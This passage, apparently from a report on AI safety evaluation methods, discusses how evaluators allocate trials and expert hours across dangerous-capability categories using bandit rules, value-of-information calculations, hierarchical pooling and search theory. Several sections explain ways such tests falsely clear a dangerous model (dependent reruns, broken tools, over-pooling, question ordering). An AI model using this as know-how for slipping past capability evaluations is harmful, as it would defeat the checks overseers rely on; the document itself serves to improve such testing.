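| 30% | 25 | 1.7% | 44 | Below 1% |
| 60% | 100 | 1.7% | 44 | About 7% |

The only category over the threshold is also the category closest to the threshold. An equal split of the budget falsely clears it four times as often as a split that gives it extra trials from categories where the answer was already fairly clear.

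The evaluator doesn't know the gaps in advance, so Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, estimate them during testing. Their method runs each category once. It then always gives the next trial to the category with the smallest value of

√(trials so far) × (estimated gap + ε)

where ε is a margin within which either answer is acceptable. Each category can have its own threshold. Suppose that after 20 trials each, three categories with a 50% threshold have 2, 6 and 11 successes. With ε at zero, their values are 1.79, 0.89 and 0.22, so the next trial goes to the third. If its success rate stayed at 55%, it would need 320 trials before the second category got another. With ε at 5 points, it would need 125.

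Without such a margin, a category almost exactly on its threshold can use up most of the budget and still be undecided. Locatelli and colleagues minimise the chance of any wrong answer, while Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, try to minimise the average number of wrong answers. The 2019 method adds a term that moves some trials back to clearer or less tested categories. The paper also shows that equal allocation can need on the order of K times the budget of the best method, where K is the number of categories. When a dangerous capability is almost exactly on its threshold, it makes sense to stop testing it and treat the threshold as crossed.

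Kher and colleagues apply a similar idea to prompts within one benchmark. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the model they tested refused most requests more than 95% of the time. The method stopped helping when they counted the requests above that rate, because nearly all of them needed many runs to confirm, which left few easy ones to take runs from. With a threshold of 80% or lower, the method saved 54% to 84% of the runs.

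The gap rule works poorly for rare events because it treats a difference of half a percentage point as equally hard to detect near zero and near 50%. For the biology threshold of 0.5%, its error formula would require about 60,000 trials to reach 95% confidence, when 598 trials with no failures are enough. An evaluator should size rare-event categories with the zero-failure bound and leave them out of the bandit. The rule also gives a false alarm in a minor category the same weight as a false clearance in biology, and counts an expert-graded trial as costing no more than an automated run.

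### Booked experts and dependent trials

Sequential rules reduce the average number of trials, but an evaluator has to book experts for closer to the maximum. In Wald's test with the 5% and 20% rates, an evaluator needs grading time for 63 trials to finish about 95% of the time, compared with 50 trials for the fixed test. If the virologists are already under contract for two weeks, stopping on the third day saves money only if they have something else to test.

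Sharing a reserve across categories reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose the same experts can grade ten categories, all with a true rate of 5%. Long and short tests partly balance out, so about 400 trials would be enough for all ten roughly 95% of the time. Booking each category separately would take 630, and ten fixed tests would take 500. Virologists can't grade cyberattacks, though, so evaluators may need a separate reserve for each kind of expert. The approach is easiest to use for automated tests, since a machine can switch to another category within minutes. It is of little use when results arrive late. If cell cultures take weeks to grow, participants will have started most of the trial before the first outcome is known.

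Dependent trials are a more serious problem because they can lead to false clearances. Suppose the 18 failures that clear a model come from six questions, each run three times, and reruns always give the same result. A model that can solve 20% of such questions would fail all six 26% of the time, compared with 1.8% for 18 separate questions. Counting each question as one trial avoids this error. Questions should also come in random order, because if the hardest come first, testers could clear a dangerous model before it reaches any question it can solve. AISI's testing software can shuffle questions, but Pilditch notes that it doesn't by default.

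A faulty set-up can do similar damage. If a broken tool makes every attempt fail, a sequential test will clear the model after 18 trials, perhaps before anyone has read a transcript. Evaluators should finish tuning the tools and prompts on practice tasks before they start counting trials. If they find a better method partway through, they should restart the count, since the earlier failures show only what the model could do with the worse method.

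## Finding which results could change a decision

A good stopping rule gets an answer from few trials, but the answer may not change what the developer does. The *value of information* is the expected reduction in loss from making a decision after seeing a test result instead of before. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the value of perfect information, which removes all uncertainty, from the value of a particular set of data. Evaluators only get the second kind, because every test has some error.

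Suppose the developer has two options, to release the model with extra safeguards or without them. Let p be the prior crossing probability, L the loss from a missed crossing, and C the cost of safeguards, which remove that loss. The test catches a share s of crossings and wrongly flags a share f of models below the threshold. If the developer adds safeguards only when the test flags the model, then

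value = min(pL, C) − [C × (sp + f(1 − p)) + (1 − s)pL]

The first term is the expected loss from the better option without a test. The bracket contains the cost of safeguards on flagged models plus the loss from crossings the test misses. If the formula gives a negative number, the value is zero, because the developer would do better to ignore the result.

### One category worked through

Suppose a missed crossing causes a loss of 40 and safeguards cause a loss of 3, both measured in the same arbitrary unit. The test catches 90% of crossings and has a 5% false-alarm rate.

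At a prior crossing probability of 10%, releasing without safeguards has an expected loss of 4, so a developer with no test would add the safeguards and accept a loss of 3. With the test, the developer adds safeguards 13.5% of the time, which contributes about 0.4 to the expected loss. The test misses a crossing 1% of the time, which adds another 0.4. The expected loss falls from 3 to about 0.8, so the test is worth about 2.2.

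| Prior crossing probability | Choice without a test | Loss without a test | Loss with the test available | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | No safeguards | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1% | No safeguards | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 7.5% | Either | 3.00 | 0.64 | 2.36 |
| 10% | Safeguards | 3.00 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 25% | Safeguards | 3.00 | 1.79 | 1.21 |
| 60% | Safeguards | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

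The value of testing peaks when the probability of a crossing is 7.5% (3/40), because adding safeguards and releasing without them are equally good there, so even weak evidence can change the decision. The further the probability is from 7.5%, the more a result has to move it to change the decision. At 60%, a clean result still leaves a 14% chance of a crossing and an expected loss of 5.5, so the developer would still add safeguards. At 0.2%, even a flag raises the probability to only 3.5%, and the developer would release without them.

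This test can change the decision only if the prior is between about 0.45% and 43.5%. Doctors use the same calculation, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced to medicine. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas for tuberculosis. A doctor should treat without testing if the probability of tuberculosis is above an upper threshold, and neither test nor treat if it is below a lower one.

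The limits depend on the test as well as the category. If a better test caught 99% of crossings, it would be worth about 0.9 at a prior of 60%, because the developer could then trust a clean result. A test has no value if the developer has already committed to the safeguards, since it will lose 3 whatever the result. Anthropic sometimes omits uplift trials for a similar reason. A test also has no value if the developer will release without safeguards whatever the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this among the ways evaluation fails, since other priorities can override accurate results.

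### What the test has to repay

The evaluator still has to subtract the value of the resources the test uses. A test that uses expert time valued at 0.3 is worth running at a prior of 10% but not at 1%.

Waiting for a test result can cost far more than the test. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) compared two hypothetical chemical tests in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*. One took a year and cost $5,000, while the other took five years and cost $5 million but gave a more precise answer. In one scenario, the slow test's information would have been worth $11.3 billion if it had arrived at once, but the wait cost $13.5 billion. The fast test's information was worth $9.8 billion, less $2.9 billion for the wait.

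People were exposed to the chemical while they waited for the results. Nobody outside the developer is exposed to an unreleased model in the same way, so delaying a release mainly hurts the developer and the people who would have used the model. The comparison fits much better once a model is on the market, and then it is a reason to use quick tests.

A very small test can have no value. In the biology example, a model over the threshold produces a working protocol in 0.5% of trials and a model below it never does. With a 10% prior and the same losses as above, the developer would add safeguards without a test. It takes 63 trials without a working protocol to bring the probability below 7.5%, so a 50-trial test can't change the decision and has no value for it. A 100-trial test is worth about 0.46 and a 200-trial test about 1.3, before subtracting the cost of grading.

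For the same reason, ignoring a relevant question can be sensible. Soloviev and Halpern (2020), in *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment*, analyse a player who can run two tests, each right 75% of the time, before deciding whether to bet that at least one of two statements is true. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 16. The player makes money on average by testing one statement twice and betting only if both results are positive, but loses money on average by testing each statement once and following the same betting rule.

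A second test is worth only the information it adds to the first. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that extra information can hurt someone who counts overlapping evidence twice, though not someone who uses it optimally. In the 60% case, one clean result leaves a 14% chance of a crossing. A second, independent clean result would lower that to 1.6% and justify release without safeguards. But if both tests use the same weak elicitation and the second was bound to repeat the first, the chance is still 14%. A developer who treated the second result as independent would release without safeguards, accepting an expected loss of 5.5 to save 3.

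### Objections to expected-loss reasoning

One objection is that evaluations have uses beyond deciding whether to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the core goal of safety evaluation as measuring risk to help people understand, monitor and mitigate it. Virology test results can help a developer identify which questions a filter needs to block, forecast the next model's abilities, or warn another developer with a similar model.

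The calculation can include these uses if they affect other decisions. Suppose a test at the 60% prior has a one in five chance of revealing a way to build equally good safeguards for 2 instead of 3. The test is then worth 0.2, even though it can't change whether the developer uses safeguards. Writing down the use also helps to choose the test. For example, a filter designer needs varied transcripts more than a precise success rate.

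This reply works less well for benefits to the public and other developers, which are hard to price and which the company paying for the test has little reason to count. Hagiwara and colleagues found a similar gap in their framework, which assigned no health benefit to showing that a chemical is safe. They suggest economists could assign such a result an "option value" for its future use. These wider benefits seem a good reason for governments to fund some tests that a developer would rationally skip.

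A more serious worry is that a company that loses money from delays will set the loss values to suit itself. If the developer in the example set the loss from a missed crossing at 4 instead of 40, even a flagged model at the 10% prior would have an expected loss of only 2.7. The developer could then skip both the test and the safeguards and describe this as the optimal decision.

People who don't profit from delay or release also disagree about such losses. De Rooij and colleagues report that the calculated threshold for treating smear-negative tuberculosis is a probability of roughly 2% to 3%, while most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. One likely reason is that doctors give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one caused by untreated disease. Likewise, if adding safeguards means a loss of 3, a developer that adds them only above a 30% chance of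 a crossing is acting as if a missed crossing meant a loss of 10.

Publishing the losses at least lets others see and dispute them. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the prior odds and the ratio of the two losses, and recommends fixing the decision criteria before testing. Publication doesn't remove the company's incentive, though, so it would be better for a regulator or another body that isn't harmed by the delay to set the severity figure.

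At a 10% prior, the test can change the decision for any missed-crossing loss between 4.5 and about 260, so settling whether the loss is 30 or 60 wouldn't change whether the test is useful. Other conclusions are more sensitive to the assumed values. When Hagiwara and colleagues doubled the maximum cost of controlling the chemical, the slow test's return went from negative to positive, though the fast test's return was still higher.

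People also disagree about the prior crossing probability. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) answer this general criticism of Bayesian methods by noting that analysts state their priors openly, so others can challenge them, and that earlier models provide some evidence about what to expect. Stating a prior openly doesn't make it right, but people with different priors can often agree on what to do next. Without the test, someone who starts at 5% would release without safeguards, and someone who starts at 20% would add them. But both would value the test at about 1.5, and both would release without safeguards after a clean result and add them after a flag.

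*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea by using imprecise probabilities instead of a single prior. The approach can't settle every dispute. If one expert starts at 0.1% and another at 60%, neither result of this test would change either expert's choice. They need a better test or a discussion of why they disagree.

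### Learning about one category from another

The calculation so far uses evidence from one category, but a surprising result in cyber may also justify changing the prior for biology. A *hierarchical model* estimates both the level of each category and how much the categories have in common. It pulls each category's estimate towards the others, most strongly where there are few data, which statisticians call *partial pooling*.

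In the earlier forecasting example, the trend predicted a biology score of 72 against a threshold of 80, with a 21% chance of crossing it. Suppose cyber forecasts have the same 8-point standard deviation, and half the variance in the forecast errors is common to both categories because some models are better all round than the trend predicts. If the cyber score is 16 points above its forecast, the biology forecast rises by 8 points and the chance of crossing the threshold rises to 50%. With the losses and test from the worked example, the biology test would then have no value, because the developer should add safeguards whatever its result.

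If the cyber score is 16 points below its forecast, the chance of a biology crossing falls to about 4%. The biology test is still worth about 1.2, but a developer with no time to run it would release without safeguards. That could be a bad mistake if the model had extra training in biology and its cyber score was irrelevant. The true chance would still be 21%, so releasing without safeguards would have an expected loss of about 8.5, compared with 3 for adding them. It therefore seems wise to be more hesitant to skip a test because of a low score in another category than to add safeguards because of a high one.

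Luettgau and colleagues developed their hierarchical models at AISI, partly for expensive evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated success rates of 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two subjects' rates.

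Another demonstration used 11,650 attempts by four models at 165 agent tasks. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed, so Luettgau and colleagues gave each task its own success rate. These examples show how the method works on ordinary benchmarks, but they don't test whether it predicts that a model will cross a dangerous capability threshold.

Pooling also reversed the direction of the estimated effect in the largest biology uplift trial. The group with language models completed the core tasks slightly less often than the internet-only group (a ratio of 0.79). Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without. The estimated ratio for the core tasks became 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a typical new task of this kind, it was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an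 85.5% probability that the models help.

None of the single-task comparisons was statistically significant in the full group. But if the burden of safeguards is small compared with the possible harm, an 85.5% probability of some uplift could be enough to justify them. The pooled figure is only suggestive, because Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and the estimates for individual tasks varied with the choice of model.

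### When the categories are less alike than assumed

The amount of pooling depends on how much the evaluator expects categories to differ. Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 20 biology trials (40%) but averages 10% in other categories, and a success rate above 20% would be worrying. If the evaluator assumes a standard deviation of 1 between categories on the log-odds scale, pooling lowers the biology estimate to about 33%. If the assumed standard deviation is 0.1, pooling lowers the estimate to about 11%, and the evaluator would clear the model because of an assumption that categories are similar.

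This is a realistic mistake. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that placed most of its probability on a standard deviation between subjects below 0.2. Thousands of answers easily outweighed that prior, but 20 answers might not, so an evaluator shouldn't copy it into a small study of dissimilar dangers.

Cancer researchers face the same problem in basket trials, which test one drug on several groups of patients who usually share a genetic marker. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, explain that sharing information between groups can improve power when samples are small, but can also bias estimates and increase error rates. *Basket trials in oncology* warns that pooling all the groups to estimate a single response rate can raise the chance of approving a drug for a group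 it doesn't help. Pooling results across capability categories could similarly hide a dangerous category among several safe ones.

A few categories provide little evidence about how similar categories are in general. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) shows a related problem with priors elicited from language models, whose answers share biases. In a simulation that treated repeated answers as independent, the coverage of nominal 90% intervals fell from 70% with one answer per model to 33% with ten. A hierarchical method kept its coverage at 90% when given the size of the shared bias, but when it estimated the bias from only two groups, its coverage fell from 86% to 68%.

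Evaluators should therefore estimate similarity from many earlier models and check the result by simulation. *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* describes the usual procedure, in which researchers choose a true response rate for each group, generate artificial data many times and count the errors. An evaluator could simulate a model that is dangerous only in biology and count how often the pooled analysis classifies it as safe.

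### Comparison with fixed confidence standards

A fixed confidence standard sets the same error limit for every category, such as 95% confidence that the event rate is below 1%. Expected-loss reasoning lets the limit depend on how bad a mistake would be in each category.

| | Fixed confidence standard | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator states | The event rate to rule out, the confidence level and the number of trials | The prior crossing probability, both losses and both error rates of the test |
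| Outsiders can recompute | The bound, from the published counts | The decision, from the published inputs |
| Main judgement | How often a dangerous model would produce the event | The prior and the losses, as well as the test's error rates |
| People best placed to check it | Statisticians with the results, and testers with positive controls | Subject experts for the prior, regulators for the losses, and testers for the error rates |

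The fixed standard is easier to audit, but it can be too strict for a mild category and too lenient for a severe one. Suppose a test catches 95% of crossings and has a 5% false-alarm rate. With a 10% prior, a clean result leaves a 0.58% chance of a crossing. If a missed crossing causes a loss of 40, the expected loss is 0.23, so safeguards that impose a loss of 3 aren't worthwhile. If a missed crossing causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 5.8 and the safeguards are worthwhile. A rule that clears any model that passes a 95% test would omit them in both cases.

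A fixed standard also needs a rule for unclear results. Hagiwara and colleagues compared a regulator who balances costs and benefits with one who decides only when the middle 90% of the uncertainty range lies entirely above or entirely below the target risk. Starting with little knowledge of the chemical's toxicity, the regulator using the 90% rule reached no decision in 69% of cases after the fast test and 36% after the slow one, while the regulator balancing costs and benefits always reached a decision. In their model, an undecided regulator left the chemical uncontrolled, which was very costly. A developer using a fixed standard could instead treat an unclear result as crossing the threshold.

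The two approaches can have the same error rates. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* notes that researchers can calibrate either kind of rule to control false positives, using simulations to estimate how often they occur. An evaluator could therefore use expected losses to decide which tests to run and how large to make them, while meeting a fixed limit on false clearances in the most severe categories.

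Outsiders can review both the prior and the losses. AISI has openly released its *HiBayES* software, so anyone with the evaluation logs can rerun an analysis with a different prior. The US Environmental Protection Agency used value of information to compare a new, quicker toxicity assessment with its traditional ones, and *BOSC Value of Information* (2024) documents a scientific peer review of that work. A developer could ask for a similar review before testing starts, when reviewers can still change the losses without knowing which decision the changes would favour.

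## Dividing one budget among six categories: a worked example

The calculations so far value one category's test at a time, but an hour that an expert spends on one test can't be spent on the others. Search theory, a branch of operations research that grew out of the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War, deals with a similar problem, which is how to divide limited hours among several places where something may be hidden. Koopman (1957) gave the standard solution in *The Theory of Search*. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, lists later uses, including the searches for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968.

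For an evaluator, the categories are the patches of sea, and a crossing is the thing that may be hidden in them.

### From hours to a chance of detection

Suppose that testers who have not yet found a crossing are equally likely to find it in any further hour. Then h hours of testing find a true crossing with probability

1 − exp(−h/c)

where c measures how slowly the category gives up its secrets. After c hours the testers have a 63% chance of having found the crossing. After 2c hours the chance is 86%, and after 3c it is 95%. Richardson gives the same formula for a search at sea, where c is the area to cover divided by the area a searcher sweeps in an hour.

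An evaluator can estimate c from positive controls. If red teamers find a known capability within 80 hours half the time, c is 80/0.693, or about 115 hours. For a test made of many short trials, c is roughly 1 divided by the product of the number of trials per hour and the event rate. If an expert grades 12 transcripts an hour and the event occurs in 0.5% of them, c is about 17 hours.

### The allocation rule

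Let w be the expected loss in a category before testing (prior times severity). If finding a crossing prevents the loss, h hours of testing reduce the expected loss to w × exp(−h/c), and the next hour averts about

(w/c) × exp(−h/c)

If the next hour would avert more in one category than in another, the evaluator should move an hour to the first. At the best split, therefore, the next hour is worth the same amount, λ, in every category that gets any time. Setting the expression above equal to λ and solving for h gives

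h = c × ln(w/(λc))

If w/c is below λ, the logarithm is negative and the category gets no hours. The size of the budget determines λ. The evaluator can guess a value, add up the resulting hours, and raise λ if the total is over budget or lower it if the total is under. Hohzaki (2016), in *Search Games*, gives the simplest case, in which c is 1 everywhere, and notes that other researchers regard Koopman's problem as the origin of the wider study of resource allocation.

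A related rule tells the evaluator where to spend the next hour. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes a searcher looking for one object among several boxes, who may miss it even when looking in the right box. Blackwell and Black independently found that the best next look is in the box with the highest value of

(current chance that the object is there × chance that a look would find it) / time per look

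Each failed look makes the next look in that box less promising, so the searcher eventually moves on. The evaluator adapts this index by multiplying it by severity, which gives the value of the next hour given above.

When a search is for a single hidden object, failing to find it in one box makes it more likely to be in each of the others. But a model can cross several thresholds or none, so finding no crossing in biology doesn't make one in cyber more likely. Conservation surveys are a closer match, because an invasive species may be present at any number of sites. In *Streamlining 'search and destroy'*, Hauser and McCarthy (2009) consider how likely the species is to be present at each site, how much detecting it there would help, and how hard it is to find.

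### Six categories and 600 hours

An evaluator has 600 expert hours to divide among six categories. The numbers below are invented, but a real evaluator would take the priors and severities from the table of estimates described earlier. Severity is in arbitrary units of loss.

| Category | Prior | Severity | Expected loss, w | c (hours) | Best number of hours | Chance of finding a crossing | Loss averted |
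|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10 | 3.0 | 50 | 110 | 89% | 2.67 |
| B | 5% | 100 | 5.0 | 200 | 265 | 73% | 3.67 |
| C | 10% | 40 | 4.0 | 100 | 180 | 83% | 3.34 |
| D | 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 25 | 45 | 83% | 0.83 |
| E | 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 250 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| F | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The expected losses add up to 14.2, and this plan averts 10.51 of that.

The first hour averts about 0.06 in A, 0.04 in each of C and D, 0.025 in B, and only 0.004 in each of E and F, so the evaluator starts with A alone. After 20 hours, another hour in A averts no more than the first hour in C or D, so the evaluator adds those two. The evaluator adds B after about 103 hours in total, and from then on B gets more of each new hour than any other category because its returns fall most slowly. By hour 600, the next hour averts 0.0066 in any of these four categories.

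E and F would get time only if the budget reached about 790 hours. Richardson points out that a plan of this type is the best possible at every moment as well as at the end. If the release slips by a week, the evaluator can carry on with the plan, because the hours already spent are also part of the best plan for the larger budget.

The value of λ also helps to set the total budget. Another 100 hours would avert a further loss of 0.58, a figure the evaluator can quote when asking for more time. The evaluator may also have reason to use fewer hours. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* considers a searcher who is free to give up. When the reward is the same wherever the object is found, the best strategy is either to search a box with the highest index or to stop. Likewise, if an expert hour would avert a loss of 0.01 on some other project, the evaluator should stop testing after about 446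 hours.

### How much simpler rules lose

Few evaluators will solve for λ, so the table shows how well cruder rules do with the same inputs. Its last column gives the number of hours the best split would need to avert as much loss as each rule does.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F | Loss averted | Equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 110 | 265 | 180 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 10.51 | 600 |
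| Proportional to expected loss | 127 | 211 | 169 | 42 | 42 | 8 | 10.29 | 568 |
| Smallest worst case | 62 | 349 | 152 | 3 | 34 | 0 | 9.63 | 486 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8.57 | 384 |
| Proportional to severity | 23 | 229 | 92 | 5 | 229 | 23 | 7.75 | 320 |

In this example, dividing hours in proportion to expected loss averts 98% as much loss as the best split, even though it ignores c. An equal split wastes more than a third of the budget. Dividing in proportion to severity alone does worst because it gives E as many hours as B, although a crossing in E is one-fifth as likely and harder to find.

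The smallest-worst-case rule minimises the largest expected loss left in any category. It leaves about 0.87 in each of A to E, whereas the best split leaves 1.33 in B. An evaluator might accept the lower total if attackers are likely to seek out whatever got the least testing. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) studied this choice for sites that need defending, using a model in which each unit of spending on a site is equally effective. The best plan against chance events was to concentrate spending on the sites where it did the most good, while the best plan against an adversary was to spread it to protect the most vulnerable sites. Neither plan matched proportional allocation.

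Results from real AI tests also favour unequal allocation. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, replayed 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks. They weighted each failure by its consequences, so that an irreversible mistake counted five times as much as a failed lookup. With 50 trials, an equal split found 25% of the weighted failures that a perfectly informed evaluator could have found. A simple rule that usually picked the task with the highest product of weight and observed failure rate found 82%, and their most elaborate method found 86%. About a third of the trials in the equal split went to tasks that the agent never failed in the recorded data.

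The gap between equal and unequal allocation is much wider there than in the six-category example. One reason is that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury count every repeat of a failure, so a method gains by returning to a task the agent has already failed. For a dangerous capability, the first success usually settles the question, and repeats add little. The advantage of unequal allocation also shrank as the budget grew. With 700 trials, the equal split found 81% and the simple rule found nearly everything.

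### When an input is wrong

Suppose the evaluator raises the prior for E from 1% to 5%, which is well within the range of possible expert disagreement. E's share then rises from nothing to about 166 hours, and B's falls from 265 to 177. E gets no time if its prior is below about 1.7%.

If the correct prior for E is 5% and the evaluator plans with 1%, the plan averts 10.51, which is 1.04 less than the best plan's 11.55. Dividing the hours in proportion to expected loss, with the correct prior, would have averted 11.49, only 0.06 less than the best plan. The opposite mistake, planning for 5% when the correct prior is 1%, loses about 0.90. In this example, questioning the prior for E is therefore likely to be worth far more than spending the same time refining the formula.

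The evaluator can't see this loss by checking the plan against the inputs that produced it, because the plan is optimal for those inputs. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes the chance of success that a searcher calculates from the true chance. It proves that the true chance approaches certainty as search time grows without limit, so a poor prior matters most when time is short. The paper also shows that merging several priors before planning can give a lower true chance of detection than making a plan from each prior and combining the plans. An evaluator whose experts disagree about E could try both methods and compare the resulting hours.

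Errors in c have a different effect. If c in category B is really 400 hours instead of 200, the best plan gives B 262 hours instead of 265, because the lower return on each hour almost exactly offsets the greater need for hours. But the planned 265 hours have only a 48% chance of finding a crossing if there is one, compared with the 73% the evaluator believed. After a clean result, the evaluator would therefore put the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at 1.4%, when it is really 2.6%.

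The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how much this can matter. Ships listened for the flight recorders' locator beacons for 31 days without hearing them, and sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they then combined the evidence about the crash with the failed searches to map where the wreck might be. Searchers using the map found the wreck within a week.

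*Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) observes that the first ships appear to have passed over the crash site, but the beacons had stopped working. If the analysts had ruled out that area as already searched, the later search would have missed the wreck too. A capability test with a broken tool is like a search for a dead beacon, because it adds hours to the record but has a close to zero chance of detecting anything.

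### Minimum hours for every category

The rule gives E and F no hours, but that result depends on very uncertain priors, so an evaluator may want to give every category some time in case the priors are wrong. Reserving 20 hours each for E and F and dividing the other 560 by the rule averts 10.37, about 1% less than the 10.51 averted without the reserve.

Twenty hours would find a crossing in F only about a third of the time, though, and in E only 8% of the time. In E, the experts would probably do better to spend the 20 hours checking whether the prior is really below 1.7%, perhaps by running a few tasks that a model near the threshold should find easy. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a scenario as verified safe when it got few trials only because it had shown no failures. For the same reason, the final report should give the 8% detection rate alongside any clean result for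 E.

Automated red teaming can more easily fit a minimum for each category into its budget. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that tests each of 12 risk categories once before favouring those where it has found failures. In a run of 1,000 rounds, that first pass takes about 1% of the budget.

### Separate budgets for compute and experts

The example has one budget, but evaluators have several that they can't freely exchange. Suppose they also have 1,000 processor-hours for automated tests, which can replace experts in C and D but are useless in the other four categories. If g is the number of processor-hours spent on a category and d is its compute scale (the counterpart of c), the chance of missing a crossing in C or D becomes exp(−h/c − g/d), where d is 200 processor-hours for C and 50 for D.

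Each budget now has its own λ. For each category, the evaluator compares c times the λ for expert hours with d times the λ for processor-hours, and uses whichever resource gives the lower figure. The evaluator uses both resources for a category only if the two figures are equal.

| Category | Expert hours | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 144 | 0 |
| B | 402 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 800 |
| D | 0 | 200 |
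| E | 45 | 0 |
| F | 9 | 0 |

The plan averts 12.27. All the compute goes to C and D, where it replaces 225 hours of expert work. That frees experts to work on E and F for the first time, so part of the compute's benefit appears there. The next expert hour would avert 0.0033 and the next processor-hour 0.00037, so the evaluator should be willing to give up about nine processor-hours for one more expert hour.

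Expert time may need to be treated as several budgets. If only virologists can test B, and they supply just 200 of the original 600 hours, the best plan averts 10.36, barely less than before. But another virologist hour would now avert twice as much as an hour from anyone else, so an evaluator with money to hire one more person would do better to hire a virologist.

### Tests with a starting cost

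The rule assumes that the first hour in a category is the most productive, but the team may need days to get access, build a test environment and brief graders before it can learn anything.

Suppose each category needs 60 hours of preparation. Testing A, B, C and D leaves 360 hours for the tests and averts 8.28. Dropping D leaves 420 hours for the other three and averts 8.58. D therefore gets nothing, although it has the highest prior of the six, because preparing its test would take longer than the 45 hours of testing it would have received. D is worth including only if preparation takes less than about 44 hours per category.

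When categories have starting costs, the evaluator has to compare combinations of categories, subtracting each combination's preparation time before applying the rule. Six categories give 63 combinations, which a spreadsheet can handle. Thirty give more than a billion, so starting with the plan that ignores preparation and trying to remove or add one category at a time is more practical. Twenty-hour minimums make no sense under these conditions, because the testers would run out of time before they finished setting up. Money is better spent between releases on building test environments that the next evaluation can reuse.

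### Where the model is unrealistic

The exponential curve is a convenient assumption. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered it fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit elsewhere, and extended Koopman's solution to other curves. Red teamers may find the obvious weaknesses on the first day and then very little, or they may learn slowly and succeed late. If the curve starts flat and then steepens, the early hours resemble setup time, and an evaluator who follows the index hour by hour may give up on a category too early.

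The plan also fixes all the hours beforehand, although testers can stop as soon as they find a crossing. With the priors above, stopping then would free about 47 of the 600 hours on average, mostly in A and D. Guillera-Arroita, Hauser and McCarthy (2014) note in *Optimal surveillance strategy for invasive species management when surveys stop after detection* that the best division of effort changes when surveys end at the first detection. An evaluator can get much of this benefit by recalculating the plan each week with the remaining hours.

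Recalculating is harder when categories are linked, because the index doesn't account for what an hour of cyber testing reveals about biology. Assaf and Zamir (1985) found in *Optimal Sequential Search* that always searching the most promising box remains the best strategy for a single object even when the searcher is unsure of the probabilities. With several objects, the best strategy can be very different. The model would also count a laboratory study twice against the budget if the study informs two categories.

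The example also leaves out false alarms. In 1986, Richardson listed false targets among the unsolved problems of search theory, along with multiple targets and the effort of switching between regions. If each of the four tested categories produced one false alarm that took 25 hours to resolve, 500 hours would remain for the search, and the loss averted would fall from 10.51 to 9.75.

Finally, the model assumes that the developer will release without safeguards unless the testers find a crossing. That is doubtful for D, which has a 50% chance of a crossing. The developer could add D's safeguards without testing, which would prevent the whole expected loss of 1 and free 45 hours for A, B and C. Allowing for the times when testing would have led to the same safeguards, this is the better choice if the safeguards impose a loss of less than about 0.76.

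## How an allocation fails and how to notice

The six-category plan can only protect against crossings in its six categories. If the model has a dangerous ability outside those categories, the evaluator can follow the allocation rule perfectly and still spend no hours testing for it.

### Dangers missing from the list

Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to overlook some dangers, partly because models learn from different material than people do. They give the example of a language model also trained on genomes, which might spot biological threats that human experts miss. Asking the same experts to list more threats wouldn't help much in finding the ones they miss for this reason.

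A better remedy is to set aside some hours for open-ended exploration, in which testers have no assigned category and look for anything worrying. Reserving 60 of the 600 hours in the six-category example would reduce the loss averted in the listed categories by about 4%, from 10.51 to 10.08.

Exploration also gives a rough idea of how much is still undiscovered. In *Good–Turing estimation*, the evaluator sorts the findings into kinds, then divides the number of kinds that turned up exactly once by the total number of findings. The result estimates the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind.

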